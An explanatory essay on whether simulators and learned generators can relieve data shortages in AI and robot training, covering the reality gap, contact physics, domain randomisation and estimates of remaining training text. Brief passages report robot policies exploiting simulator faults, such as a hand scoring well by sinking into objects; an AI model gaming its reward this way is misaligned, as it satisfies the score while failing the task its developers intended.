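# Simulators, data shortages and synthetic data: can learned generators relieve the limits on training AI?

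## What are simulators, synthetic data and learned generators?

A machine-learning system learns from data, such as text that people have written, recordings of people doing a task, or the results of its own attempts. When such data is hard to get, developers often make some. *Synthetic data* is training data that a program produces, rather than data recorded from the world. The program may be a *simulator*, which computes what happens in a situation from rules that people wrote, such as equations of motion or the rules of a game. Or it may be a *learned generator*, a model that has learned from examples to produce similar ones, such as text, images, video, or robot movements. *Generated data* is synthetic data that comes from a learned generator.

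*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) gives the usual reasons for wanting synthetic data. Real measurements can be expensive, slow or hazardous, and privacy rules and commercial secrecy keep much existing data out of reach. Simulators are the older remedy. A newer proposal is to train a generator on whatever recordings exist, then use its output as if it were more recordings, or as a place for an AI to practise. The example of a robot arm learning to pour beans from a cup into a bowl can illustrate how this is supposed to work.

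### Learning from examples and from practice

The trained model that chooses the arm's actions is called its *policy*. It takes in the robot's current camera images and joint positions, and sometimes a typed instruction, and outputs the next short sequence of movements. There are two main ways to train it.

The first is imitation. A person steers the arm through, say, two hundred pours while a computer logs what the camera saw and what the arm did. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the simplest version, behaviour cloning, as ordinary supervised learning on pairs of state and action. Training adjusts the policy to minimise the average difference between its proposed actions and the expert's across the logged pairs. Nobody has to define a good pour, but the method assumes that the expert poured well. A well-known weakness is covariate shift, a mismatch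 between the situations in the demonstrations and the ones the robot meets. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) counts it among the main obstacles to relying on such policies. If a small error tilts the cup further than any demonstrator did, the policy has no example to copy.

Reinforcement learning replaces the expert with a score. The arm pours, and a program hands out a reward, perhaps one point for each bean in the bowl and minus one for each bean on the table. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward, which *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source library for robot learning, writes in the standard way as

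J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A policy can learn from its own spills in this way, which is hard to do by imitation. The price is the number of attempts. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, a survey of the field, call reinforcement learning on physical robots slow, expensive, difficult to reset and potentially unsafe. (Someone has to pick up the beans.) This is not a law of nature. *LeRobot* cites a method that starts from existing data, learns the reward from examples and lets a person step in, and that reaches near-perfect success on some difficult manipulation tasks within one or two hours of real practice. Still, two hours per task is a lot if the robot is to have thousands of tasks.

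### Computing a pour and learning one

A simulator moves the practice into a computer. Matl, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring the Material Properties of Granular Media for Robotic Tasks*, simulated the pouring of about 2,000 grains. Their program advanced in steps of 1/600 of a second, using the laws of mechanics at each step to calculate how the grains in contact pushed on one another and on the ground. Three coefficients governed the contacts: sliding friction, rolling friction, and restitution, which determines how much speed a grain keeps when it bounces.

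The record of such a run is called a *simulation trace*, and a policy trains on these traces. Once the program exists, producing more of them takes little beyond computing time. *Robot Pouring* (2025), a study of why robots spill, used 6,000 simulated pours of marbles under randomly varied conditions, which would be tedious to repeat with a real robot arm.

The rules leave things out, though. Matl and colleagues made every grain a perfectly rigid sphere of the same size and mass, with no stickiness and negligible air resistance. Real couscous grains are closer to rounded cylinders. The researchers also could not look up the friction coefficients, so they poured real couscous through a funnel, photographed the heap with a depth camera, and inferred which settings would make the simulated spheres settle in a similar heap. These settings may differ from the true friction of couscous, since they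 may partly compensate for the wrong shape. The calibrated simulator's predictions still carried over to a real robot pouring grain into a bowl.

Skills learned from simulated or generated experience often fail in the real world. The difference between that experience and the real thing is called the *reality gap*, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) traces it to the abstractions and approximations that every simulation contains. In *Manipulation of Granular Materials by Learning Particle Interactions* (2021), for example, a robot poured ground coffee along trajectories worked out in simulation, but the simulated particles sometimes leaked through a solid body. A policy trained in such a simulator would learn from that error.

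A learned generator fits the regularities in many recorded examples, such as pours, without being given rules for friction. *Learning Robotic Manipulation of Granular Media* (Schenck, Tompson and colleagues, 2017) is an early, small example. Seven robot arms scooped pinto beans from one place in a tray and dumped them in another, about 15,000 times in all. A neural network then learned to take a planned scoop and a map of the heap's height, in cells of about a centimetre, and predict the height map afterwards.

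The plain network had trouble conserving mass. The amount of beans it predicted in the dump did not match the amount it had taken out in the scoop. Schenck and colleagues therefore built a second network with one half for the scoop and one for the dump, and passed the total removed by the first half to the second. The two networks predicted about equally well on held-out data, but the structured one did clearly better when the robots used them to choose scoops. In a task of heaping beans into the shape of the letter G, the plain network did slightly worse than a crude hand-written rule, though each result is an average over three runs, so the small difference is weak evidence. All the networks had also begun their training on that rule's predictions, because they worked better that way. The best learned model of beans thus contained a fair amount of physics supplied by people, just as the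 simulator of couscous contained numbers fitted to data. Simulators and learned generators are two ends of a range, distinguished by whether most of their rules come from people or from data.

### How generators produce new examples

A *language model* processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A program draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Because the draw is random, one prompt can yield many different continuations. Training adjusts the model so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next in human writing.

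A *diffusion model* is the common choice for generating images and video. During training, a program adds random noise to real pictures, and the network learns to remove it. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly until a picture remains. A text prompt or a first frame guides the process, and different starting noise gives a different result.

A *world model* is a learned generator that predicts what an agent will observe next, given what it has observed and what it does. Hou and colleagues write this as a probability distribution,

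p(x_{t+1:t+H} | x_t, a_{t:t+H−1}, l),

that is, how likely each course of the next H states x is, given the present state, the planned actions a and an instruction l. The term names a job, and the mechanism inside can be of several kinds; many current world models for robots are video diffusion models. What matters is the dependence on a. If the arm tilts the cup sooner, the predicted beans have to fall sooner. A video generator that shows the same handsome pour whatever the arm does is not a world model in this sense, however real the beans look. The bean network of Schenck and colleagues was one, with heights in a tray in place of video.

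### Three uses of a generator

One use is to make extra training examples. In *DreamGen*, Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025) took a video model already trained on internet video and trained it further on recordings of a humanoid robot picking up and putting down objects. They then gave the model a first frame and an instruction, such as to pour water, and it generated videos of the robot doing so. Videos contain no motor commands, so a second model, called an inverse dynamics model, inferred the movements that would lead from one frame to another. The videos and inferred movements then served as demonstrations for imitation.

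The robot's score on pouring water rose from 40 to 55 out of 100, although no one had ever steered it through a pour. Picking up the bottle earned half marks, so the robot may not have poured at all when it scored 40. If a trial without pouring could earn at most half marks, a score of 55 means that at least one trial in ten included some pouring. The gain is real but modest. Although the task was new to the robot, the video model had probably seen pouring in its internet training data.

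A generator can also serve as a practice environment. The policy outputs a movement, the world model predicts the next view, and in many systems it or a companion model also returns a reward. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as it would on the real arm, but without spills to clean up. This use demands more of the generator than producing demonstrations does. Developers can discard a bad demonstration video, but in a practice environment each predicted view becomes the starting point for the next, so errors build up.

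The remaining use is testing a policy before deployment. The policy stays fixed, and engineers run it in generated scenes to estimate how often it would succeed or which of two versions is better. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) did this for Google's robot policies inside a video model. According to Hou and colleagues, the simulator was used to evaluate policies offline, try them in situations unlike their training data, and probe for unsafe behaviour. Such a test has to rank policies in the order they would rank in reality. Hou and colleagues point out that realistic pictures are not enough for this, because a world model that wrongly shows a policy succeeding corrupts the results engineers need.

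In all three uses, developers can add a *verifier*, a check from outside the generator that accepts or rejects its output. The verifier can be a proof checker, a software test, a physical trial or a human expert. In *Robotic Manipulation by Imitating Generated Videos Without Physical Demonstrations* (Patel, Mohan and colleagues, 2025), a robot copied generated videos of tasks such as watering a plant. Before the robot moved, a separate model, GPT-4o, checked whether four frames from the video showed the commanded action. If they didn't, the system generated another video, up to five times. With this filter, generated videos worked as well as real ones across four tasks.

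However, a verifier can only catch errors in what it examines. Four still frames can show that a video depicts the wrong action, but they show much less about whether the water moves realistically. If all five attempts failed, the system used the last one anyway. The final measure was also lenient, since a pour counted as a success if the spout of the can ended up above the plant.

### The argument for generators

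With these terms in hand, the case for the proposal is short.

1. Poor simulators, scarce data or repetitive data limit the training of AI systems.
2. A generator can learn from recordings, without anyone writing the rules by hand.
3. Its output is cheap, and its users can steer it towards what is missing.
4. So generated data can bypass the limit.

Jang and colleagues make nearly this argument for their robot system. They say that collecting demonstrations by hand for every new task is laborious, and that simulation takes much manual engineering and still leaves a reality gap, so a video world model should generate the data.

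Premise 2 is broadly right, though the pinto beans suggest that some hand-written structure may still help a good deal. The word "cheap" in premise 3 is relative. Patel and colleagues name the amount of computing it needs as the main downside of video generation, but a computer can run overnight, much longer than a person can keep steering a robot arm.

The rest of premise 3 is contested. A generator can produce a video of a pour from a jug that appears in no recording, but a policy may not learn anything from it that is both new and true. If the generator only rearranges what the recordings contained, the policy could perhaps have learned as much from the recordings. The extra example then has little *marginal information*, meaning that it hardly reduces the uncertainty left by the examples already there. If the generator goes beyond the recordings, something has to make its additions correct,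 or the policy will learn false things about beans. Where later generators train on the output of earlier ones, the damage can accumulate into *model collapse*, a loss of variety and accuracy over the generations.

*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compared two world models as sources of practice data for the same starting policies, with equal budgets for generation and training. One model had extra training to make its videos follow the robot's actions faithfully. That model yielded 13.0% and 22.3% more usable trajectories in two comparisons, and policies trained on its data succeeded 12 to 24 percentage points more often on four real-robot tasks. Each success rate came from 25 trials, so the difference is three to six trials per task and the exact figures are uncertain, though the direction was the same on all four tasks.

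The limits in premise 1 also place different demands on a generator. If beans leak through the cup in a simulator, the generator has to get right the contacts that the written rules get wrong, and it needs recordings that show them. If only forty pours exist, it has to extend to cups, bowls and accidents that the forty never included, with little evidence of what happens there. If there are ten thousand pours, all from the same cup at the same angle, more of the same adds almost nothing, however accurate it is, and the generator has to produce the unusual pours it has seen least. Success against one of these limits is therefore weak evidence that a generator can overcome the others.

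## What can simulators not yet reproduce?

The makers of a learned generator need to know where a simulator's faults lie in order to make up for them. Some faults come from the calculation itself, and others from facts about the world that nobody has measured or that nobody thought to include.

### One step of a simulation

A physics simulator introduces errors at every stage of each short time step, as it detects which bodies touch, solves for the forces between them, moves everything to its new position, and renders what the robot's cameras and other sensors would register.

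Detecting contacts between detailed shapes is slow, so simulators use simpler shapes instead, such as the convex hull, the shape left by shrink-wrapping an object. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of 113 methods for controlling multi-fingered robot hands, Abuelsamen (2026) points out that a single hull fills an object's hollows with solid material that does not appear in the rendered image. The cup from the pouring example would become a solid block with the beans lying on top. An engineer would notice this and build the cup from several pieces, but could more easily miss a fingertip with a slightly wrong curve.

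The contact forces should obey three physical laws, which Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, use to compare simulators:

- The Signorini condition: bodies never overlap, and they push on each other only while they touch. If g is the gap and f_n the push, then g ≥ 0, f_n ≥ 0 and g·f_n = 0.
- Coulomb's law: the friction force f_t is at most the push times a friction coefficient μ, so |f_t| ≤ μf_n.
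- The maximum dissipation principle: friction on a sliding body acts in the direction that removes energy fastest.

Solving for all three at once is hard, so simulators relax one or another. In Abuelsamen's account of the comparison, two common physics engines, PhysX and Bullet, keep the Signorini condition but distort the direction of friction. Another, MuJoCo, handles friction better but applies a force to a sliding body slightly before it touches anything. Grasps are especially hard to simulate because several fingers press on one light object, and many combinations of forces would hold it equally still. Some solvers then add jamming forces that do not exist in reality and that vanish once the object slides.

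A simulator adds error when it advances the state because it jumps from one instant to the next. Suppose the solver leaves a finger still closing on an object at 5 centimetres per second. A step of 1/120 of a second, the length used in a well-known simulation of a robot hand, then pushes the finger about 0.4 millimetres into the object. Shorter steps reduce the error but take more computing. Abuelsamen describes an older test in which researchers closed a simulated hand around a capsule and looked for the longest step at which each of four engines kept the capsule in the hand. These longest steps differed by a factor of 500, though the researchers had written one of the engines themselves and used very simple shapes.

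Overlap can also teach a robot the wrong behavior. In another study in the survey, a simulated hand could score better by sinking deep into an object, because the object became tangled in the hand and could not fall. A policy trained on that score might learn a grip that no real hand can use.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* lists effects that simple camera models omit, such as lens flare and the distortion from reading out an image row by row. Real sensor noise varies with distance, surface and motion, but many simulators add random noise of a fixed size. Touch is even harder to simulate. One touch-sensor simulator that Abuelsamen examines covers only slow, steady contact and omits slip, which is what a hand most needs to feel.

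Even with exact equations, a simulator would need the right values for quantities such as friction, which changes as surfaces wear. Simulators also rarely model the delay in a real motor's response, the play in its gears, or its loss of power as the battery's voltage drops.

### Cloth, liquids, people and scenes

Simulators can handle cloth, liquids and soft food, but Xue, Ben and colleagues (2025), who trained a humanoid robot entirely in simulation for *VIRAL*, argue that the obstacle is setting up each case. Engineers could simulate scooping rice or cutting garlic, but each scene needs its own tuning, and a home is full of different boxes, garments and oil stains. Xue and colleagues say that tuning all of this would arguably take more work than recording real examples. Tuning also can't stop tiny initial differences in turbulent fluids from growing until the simulated flow no longer matches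 the real one.

Somebody also has to build the scenes. A simulated dishwashing task needs dishes of the right shapes, clean and dirty states, and rules for how a dish changes from one state to the other. It also needs a reward, and a badly chosen one may lead the policy to exploit a fault in the simulator instead of washing the dishes. This work is manageable for one task, but a household has thousands of tasks.

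People are harder to simulate than dishes. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, simulators usually give them fixed patterns of motion and simple reactions to the robot, while real people respond to context and often behave irrationally. A robot trained among simulated people who always step aside may act as if real people will too.

A simulation also has to start from the right conditions. In *I changed my mind about world models*, Lorica (2026) relays an example from the roboticist Ken Goldberg, in which an AI model received a physics engine and a short video of a robot wiping ink off a metal bar, and built a simulation of the task by itself. This suggests that building scenes may come to take less labour. But in one trial the real robot pushed the bar over, because the video did not reliably show how heavy it was.

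### Domain randomisation

A policy can succeed in reality without a perfect simulator. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* distinguishes the reality gap from the *performance gap*,

G(π) = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|,

the difference between a policy's expected total reward in the simulator and on the real robot. A perfect simulator would close this gap, but so would a policy that copes with the simulator's errors. (So would a policy that fails equally badly in both, which is why a small gap is not enough.)

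*Domain randomisation* aims for a policy that copes. Instead of guessing one value for the friction of beans, engineers choose a range and draw a new value for each practice run. They do the same for masses, delays, lighting and camera positions. If ξ stands for all these settings and p(ξ) for the distribution they come from, training looks for the policy that maximises

E_{ξ∼p(ξ)}[J_ξ(π)],

its average score across the variations. If the real settings fall inside the ranges, the policy should treat reality as another variation.

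The best-known early example is OpenAI's five-fingered robot hand. OpenAI trained the hand in heavily randomised simulations, first to turn objects to a chosen orientation and then, in 2019, to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. According to Abuelsamen, training for the turning task took 30 hours on 6,144 processor cores and eight graphics chips, and a later simulator reproduced it in under an hour on a single chip.

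Xue and colleagues used the same method on a humanoid that walks between two tables, puts down one object and picks up another. They varied lighting, materials, camera positions and sensor delays, and the robot succeeded in 54 of 59 consecutive real trials. An expert steering the same robot by remote control succeeded every time, and a beginner 73% of the time. The success rate fell by 35% when the researchers trained a policy without visual randomisation, but they measured that fall in a simulator with all the variations switched on. This shows that a policy trained without variety handles it badly, but doesn't establish that randomisation helps on a real robot.

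Randomisation can vary only the properties that the simulator has settings for. If the simulator models beans as rigid spheres, varying their friction will not make them squash. Someone also has to choose ranges wide enough to include the real values, and a single policy then has to work across those ranges.

### Why walking transfers better than handling objects

Training in simulation works well enough for legged robots that it has become standard. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) describes nearly all modern research on robot walking as starting in simulation. Learning a stable gait takes tens of millions of interactions, which would require months of continuous operation on a physical robot. In manipulation (handling objects), robots still learn mainly by imitating real recordings.

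The approximations in simulated contact do more harm when a hand holds an object than when a robot walks, and part of the reason is physical. A walking robot makes a few brief contacts with ground far heavier than itself, while a hand holds a light object through many lasting contacts. Abuelsamen reports that, in a comparison by Le Lidec and colleagues, the choice of contact model hardly affected the speed of a simulated four-legged robot on flat ground, and differences appeared only on rough, slippery terrain. Abuelsamen also reports that a set of two-handed grasps succeeded 54% of the time in one simulator and about half as often in another with lower friction.

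The range of situations matters too. Xue and colleagues say that walking has a "sweet spot" where engineers can vary a few quantities, such as terrain and mass, and get a policy that generalises, but they think nobody has found the equivalent for manipulation. *Sumo* (2026), a paper on legged robots that move objects with their whole bodies, says that rewards for walking have become fairly standard, but that the objects a robot may have to handle are too diverse for randomisation to cover fully.

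Walking studies do not always report success rates, which would make the comparison firmer. *AGILE* (2026) reports that five humanoid skills, including standing up and dancing, carried over to real robots. It supports this with demonstrations because the researchers had no motion-capture system to measure the movements.

Paired simulation and real-world figures for manipulation vary widely. *Kinematic-Tactile Aligned Dexterous Retargeting with Contact Wrench Space Alignment* (2026) tested an existing method, ManipTrans, on moving a cup filled with rice or beads without dropping it. *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* (2026) trained a flexible, tendon-driven arm to grasp objects and operate a switch. Abuelsamen also cites a robot-arm policy that did far worse in the simulator than in reality.

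| Task | Success in simulation | Success on hardware | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a filled cup with ManipTrans | 43 of 60 | 0% | *Kinematic-Tactile Aligned Dexterous Retargeting with Contact Wrench Space Alignment* |
| Grasping with a soft arm | 73 of 100 | 16 of 21 | *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* |
| Operating a switch with a soft arm | 73 of 100 | 18 of 23 | *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* |
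| One policy on a robot arm | 6 of 50 | 47 of 50 | Abuelsamen |

The fall to zero comes from a paper that tested ManipTrans as a baseline for its own method, under its own conditions, so the result may not reflect ManipTrans at its best. The soft arm shows that rich contact does not always rule out transfer. Its designers think demonstration quality and policy capacity limited its performance, since two tasks with different physical demands gave nearly the same results.

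*DexArena* (2026), a set of test tasks for robot hands, suggests that contact can stop skills from transferring from simulation to real hands. Even after calibration, contacts among several fingers remained sensitive to small errors in geometry, friction and motor behaviour. But Abuelsamen found that papers mostly blame contact without measuring its effect. In one paper that did measure it, a robot succeeded in 8 of 10 real grasps when its simulated dynamics were most accurate and in none of 10 when they were least accurate. Where other researchers have isolated a cause, it has more often been perception or motors than contact. The physical explanation for the advantage of walking is therefore plausible, but few hardware experiments have tested it directly.

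### Can a simulator replace the data it depends on?

The journalist Timothy B. Lee draws a general lesson from such difficulties in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. He doubts that AI could practise in simulated worlds until it far surpassed people, as chess programs did by playing against themselves. The relevant part of his argument is roughly as follows.

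1. Practice in a simulator builds a real skill only if the simulator matches reality in the respects that matter for that skill.
2. For many real tasks, nobody can get those respects right without data from the real world.
3. So for those tasks an accurate simulator depends on real-world data and cannot replace it.

In chess, premise 2 is false. The rules are complete, everyone knows the starting position, and a win on a digital board counts as a real win. Much software is similar, because an agent can practise on the actual program.

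Premise 2 is hard to deny when a task depends on other people's decisions. Lee imagines a government that wants an AI to plan an invasion by practising in simulation. The AI would need to know where the enemy's troops are, which weapons they have hidden and how good their morale is, and no AI can deduce such facts from physics. The government also can't hold practice invasions to collect data. Waymo has simulated far more miles than it has driven, but it still needed the real miles to check and improve its simulator.

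Most robotics lies between these cases, and there the conclusion doesn't follow, because a simulator may need some real data and still save much more. Xue and colleagues calibrated their robot's fingers by recording one grasp-and-release motion and adjusting the simulated joints until they moved the same way. They then trained the policy on no real recordings. *TDC* (2026), a paper on tasks that depend on contact forces, notes that calibrating a simulator or adapting a policy on the real robot still takes real data. This supports Lee's premise but doesn't establish how much real data is needed.

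Whether to simulate a task depends on how much work it takes to make the simulator good enough, compared with recording the task directly. Walking has few unknowns, so simulation is easily the better choice. For particular manipulation tasks, Xue and colleagues say that a few days of good human demonstrations can often beat months of engineering a simulation. They are unusually credible on this because they had just made a simulation succeed.

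Lee also argues that simulators may miss failures that nobody has seen yet. Suppose an AI designs rockets by launching them in a simulator. Simulating every atom is impossible, so the simulator's designers have to decide what to leave out, which requires knowing how rockets fail. For example, fuel may slosh in its tank and push the rocket off course. Designers who understand sloshing well enough to simulate it could probably avoid the mistake in a real prototype. If they don't understand it, they may overlook it in the simulator too.

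Lee's claim is a little too strong, because a simulator can reveal failures that no designer imagined, provided they follow from rules it contains. If it models the fuel in a tank as a liquid, sloshing will appear whether or not anyone expected it. But someone first has to model the fuel as a liquid instead of a fixed weight, and Lee can reply that ignorance causes the problem by leading designers to choose wrongly. Xue and colleagues make the same point about households, where a pet may interfere with a task in ways that no simulated kitchen includes.

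### Does a learned generator escape the problem?

Nobody writes a learned generator's rules by hand, so it may reproduce fuel sloshing that appears in its training recordings even if no engineer has noticed it.

The recordings still have to come from the real world. Runway's *accelerating robot policy evaluation* presents a learned world model as a way to rank robot policies without building test scenes by hand. The company also says that the best world model for robotics will need large-scale data covering the full diversity of real-world physics. This is close to Lee's premise, though Runway has good reason to play it down.

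A learned generator can train on internet video, which exists in huge amounts, whereas calibrating a simulator usually takes measurements of a particular robot and its objects. Using video could therefore save a lot of data collection. But in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, a survey of training data for robots, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) judge that general images, video and text convey nothing about contact or the consequences of actions. That seems too sweeping for video, since a clip of someone pouring beans shows where they land, though not how hard the person gripped the cup. The AI that built the simulator could not tell the weight of Goldberg's metal bar from the clip, and a generator given the same clip could not either.

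A generator may be worse than a simulator at reproducing failures that nobody has recorded. Equations of motion still apply to a rocket that no one has launched, but the regularities a generator has learned from past launches may not extend to a new design. Lorica concludes from Goldberg's experiment that companies selling learned world models need to show what their models add, since an AI and an ordinary physics engine made so much progress on a narrow industrial task.

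### Combining written physics with learned models

The choice need not be exclusive. In a *learned residual model*, engineers keep the simulator and train a network to predict its errors. In the simplest form, the next state is

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + r(s_t, a_t),

where f is the simulator's prediction from the present state and action, and r is the correction learned from real recordings. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* cites uses in fast drone flight, where the network supplies aerodynamic forces that the equations miss, and in a soft pneumatic arm. The written physics handles what people understand, so the network needs to learn only the remainder.

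*Real-to-simulation reconstruction* starts from a particular place and task. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system from SceniX, a robotics company that joined World Labs in July 2026. The system captures a robot, its surroundings, the objects and demonstrations of the task, rebuilds them as an interactive simulation, and varies the layout, lighting and physics. World Labs claims that policies trained there transferred to real robots with "zero real-world training data", and that five of them, on tasks such as routing cables and moving test tubes, each ran for an hour without human intervention. Even if the policies trained on no real recordings, the simulator was built from real recordings, including the demonstrations. If the results hold up, they show how much training a small amount of real data can support, which is compatible with Lee's premise.

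World Labs also tested whether its simulator can predict which version of a policy will do better at passing a cube between two arms. It ran each version 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times on hardware, and reports that the rankings agreed. The company says this is enough for choosing between versions, but a factory manager deciding whether to buy the robot would want the actual success rate, which a simulator can get wrong. One policy on the project page for NVIDIA's *SimFoundry*, a system that automates the building of simulated scenes, succeeded 28% of the time in simulation and 16% in the real world, although NVIDIA says the system's predictions closely track reality.

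A generator can also invent the scenes and leave the physics to a simulator. Horizon Robotics' *Scaling Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* reports that practice in such scenes, together with domain randomisation, raised a robot's real-world success rate from 21.7% to 75%. Because the two were combined, this gain does not show how much the invented scenes contributed. The paper separately reports that practice in more scenes improved performance in unfamiliar ones.

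Generative repainting changes only the appearance of a simulation. NVIDIA's Cosmos Transfer model takes simulated video, along with maps of depth, edges and object outlines, and produces realistic footage with the same layout but different lighting, textures or weather. NVIDIA claims that this eases the move from simulation to reality, but its description gives no success rates on real robots. Repainting makes sense as a way to fix errors in the rendered camera images. It cannot be expected to fix errors in how objects touch, because it is designed to preserve the simulator's positions and movements. If beans leak through the side of a simulated cup, they should leak through the repainted one as well.

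## How can training data be too scarce, or plentiful and still teach little?

Developers who find a task too hard to simulate have to rely on recordings, and recordings can fall short in several ways. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay on whether a lack of data could hold back AI, distinguishes three shortages:

- Quantity: the developer needs more data of the kind already at hand, such as more encyclopaedia articles.
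- Quality: the data covers the right skills but shows them done too poorly. Expert step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems would help, and so would throwing out bad examples.
- Coverage: the dataset lacks some knowledge or skill altogether. For example, it may contain many finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built one.

In these terms, the robot with only forty recorded pours lacks quantity, and also quality if a clumsy operator recorded them. The robot with ten thousand pours from the same cup lacks coverage, because its data includes no jugs.

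These categories overlap. Forethought treats the worked mathematics example as a problem of quality and the worked spreadsheet example as one of coverage, although the steps are missing in both. The division is still useful because more data of the same kind can relieve only a shortage of quantity.

### How much human text is left?

The quantity of training data is easiest to measure for text. *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report from Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that there are 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens of public text written by people. (A token is about 0.8 of an English word.) The datasets used to train leading language models have grown by a factor of 2.7 each year. At that pace, a single training run could use all of this text before 2030. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* adds that there is enough text to keep scaling until at least 2027.

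"Running out" here means that one model's training set has grown as large as the stock of text. Developers can reuse that text to train the next model, but they can no longer improve the next model by adding more text.

Researchers have already pushed back their forecast of when training text will run out. In *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues put the date between 2026 and 2032 and estimated the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens.

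Most of the change came from what the researchers counted. They had earlier estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half of it from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. In 2023, Penedo and colleagues showed that carefully filtered web pages can make better training text than curated collections, which multiplied the estimate by five. The same year, Muennighoff and colleagues showed that a model can train on the same text several times without much harm, which multiplied it by another two to five, bringing it to 100 to 250 trillion tokens.

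The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still gives a much lower figure, about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text, and says that models already train on datasets approaching this limit. Villalobos and colleagues had already revised that figure upwards in 2024. The disagreement is therefore probably more about which text is good enough to count, and whether to count repeated training on the same text, than about how much text exists.

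A forecast can be badly wrong about the stock of text and still be only a few years out on when it will run out. If datasets grow by a factor of 2.7 each year, a stock thirty times as large lasts only about three and a half years longer, since 2.7^3.4 is roughly 30. Doubling the stock would add about eight months.

Developers' choices can shift the date by similar amounts. For a fixed amount of computing, a language model performs best with about 20 tokens of training text for each of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. But small models are cheaper to run, so developers often train a smaller model on far more text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Meta's Llama 3-70B exceeded the ratio about tenfold. They calculated that the stock would last until 2027 if developers exceeded the ratio fivefold, but only until 2025 if they did so a hundredfold. Epoch AI notes that training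 models to reason takes relatively little human text, so human-written datasets may grow more slowly, which would make the stock last longer.

Images, audio and video might enlarge the public stock of training data tenfold or more. This estimate depends on the conversion rate between media, and Epoch AI says the right rate is unclear. Villalobos and colleagues count one second of video as about 30 tokens, but a second of video isn't necessarily as useful as 30 tokens of prose. Bengio and colleagues point out that a video frame carries less meaning than a paragraph, and that developers would need new techniques to extract what is useful.

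Forethought judges that the limited quantity and quality of data are already somewhat reducing the gains from training on more text, but it gives no measurement. For automating AI research, it is more worried about gaps in what the data covers, because there is plenty of computer code to learn from but much less data that shows good taste in choosing research questions.

### How far behind is robot data?

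Goldberg (2025) estimates in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train large models. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of data, collected by logging video and motor positions while people steered robots through tasks.

The larger figure is plausible. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break for 100,000 years would read about 13 trillion words, or roughly 16 trillion tokens, which is in the range of the training sets that Bengio and colleagues describe.

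Goldberg then says that, at current rates, it would take 100,000 years to collect as much robot data as ChatGPT was trained on. He goes on to propose a faster route, so he can't mean this as a forecast. If robot datasets grew 2.7 times a year, as text datasets have, they would close a gap of 100,000 to 1 in less than twelve years. Growth that fast would be hard to achieve, because most robot data has to be produced by a person steering a robot, whereas developers of language models could copy text that people had already written for other reasons.

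A robot also probably doesn't need 100,000 years of robot data. It can learn what a jug looks like from ordinary images, and Jang and colleagues' humanoid benefited from a model trained on internet video. Forethought expects future learning algorithms to need no more examples of a task than a person does. If so, the gap would be far smaller than the comparison suggests, but nobody has built such algorithms yet.

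The best evidence that hours are the wrong unit for measuring training data comes from Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded. Its machines collected 22 years of real robot data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages, or about seven seconds of data per package. That is many times the largest dataset in Goldberg's comparison. The data is very useful for sorting packages but unlikely to teach a robot to fold a towel.

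Ye and colleagues built a more varied collection by converting selected data from six families of robot datasets into a common format. It contains 10,207.57 hours in 972,324 episodes, but some of it comes from simulators, so the total for physical robots is lower. They also find that certain kinds of experience remain scarce however many hours people record. These include touch, such as forces and the state of a contact, and failure and recovery, such as a hand catching a cup that starts to slip. The shortage of failures and recoveries is unsurprising because demonstrators usually try to do the task well.

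Industry could supply far more hours of data. Thousands of industrial robots work around the clock, but their owners save little of what they record. Goldberg says this is partly because the work is repetitive, and a robot that welds the same seam all day produces recordings that hardly vary. Even if every factory saved all its data, a household robot might learn very little from it.

### How much does one more example teach?

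Information theory gives a way to express how little the next weld adds. Let θ stand for whatever the learner is trying to find out, and x₁, …, xₙ for the examples it already has. The marginal information in the next example is

I(θ; x_{n+1} | x₁, …, xₙ) = H(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) − H(θ | x₁, …, x_{n+1}),

where H, the entropy, measures the learner's remaining uncertainty about θ, averaged over what the examples may turn out to be. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

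Suppose that θ is the chance that a robot spills beans when it pours from a certain cup. As it records independent pours, the margin of error of its estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Entropy falls with the logarithm of that margin, so for a model with d parameters of this well-behaved kind

H(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ C − (d/2) ln n,

where C does not depend on n. Subtracting the same expression for n + 1 examples gives

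I ≈ (d/2) ln((n + 1)/n) ≈ d/(2n).

With one parameter, the next pour adds about 0.005 nats after 100 pours, and about 0.00005 nats after 10,000.

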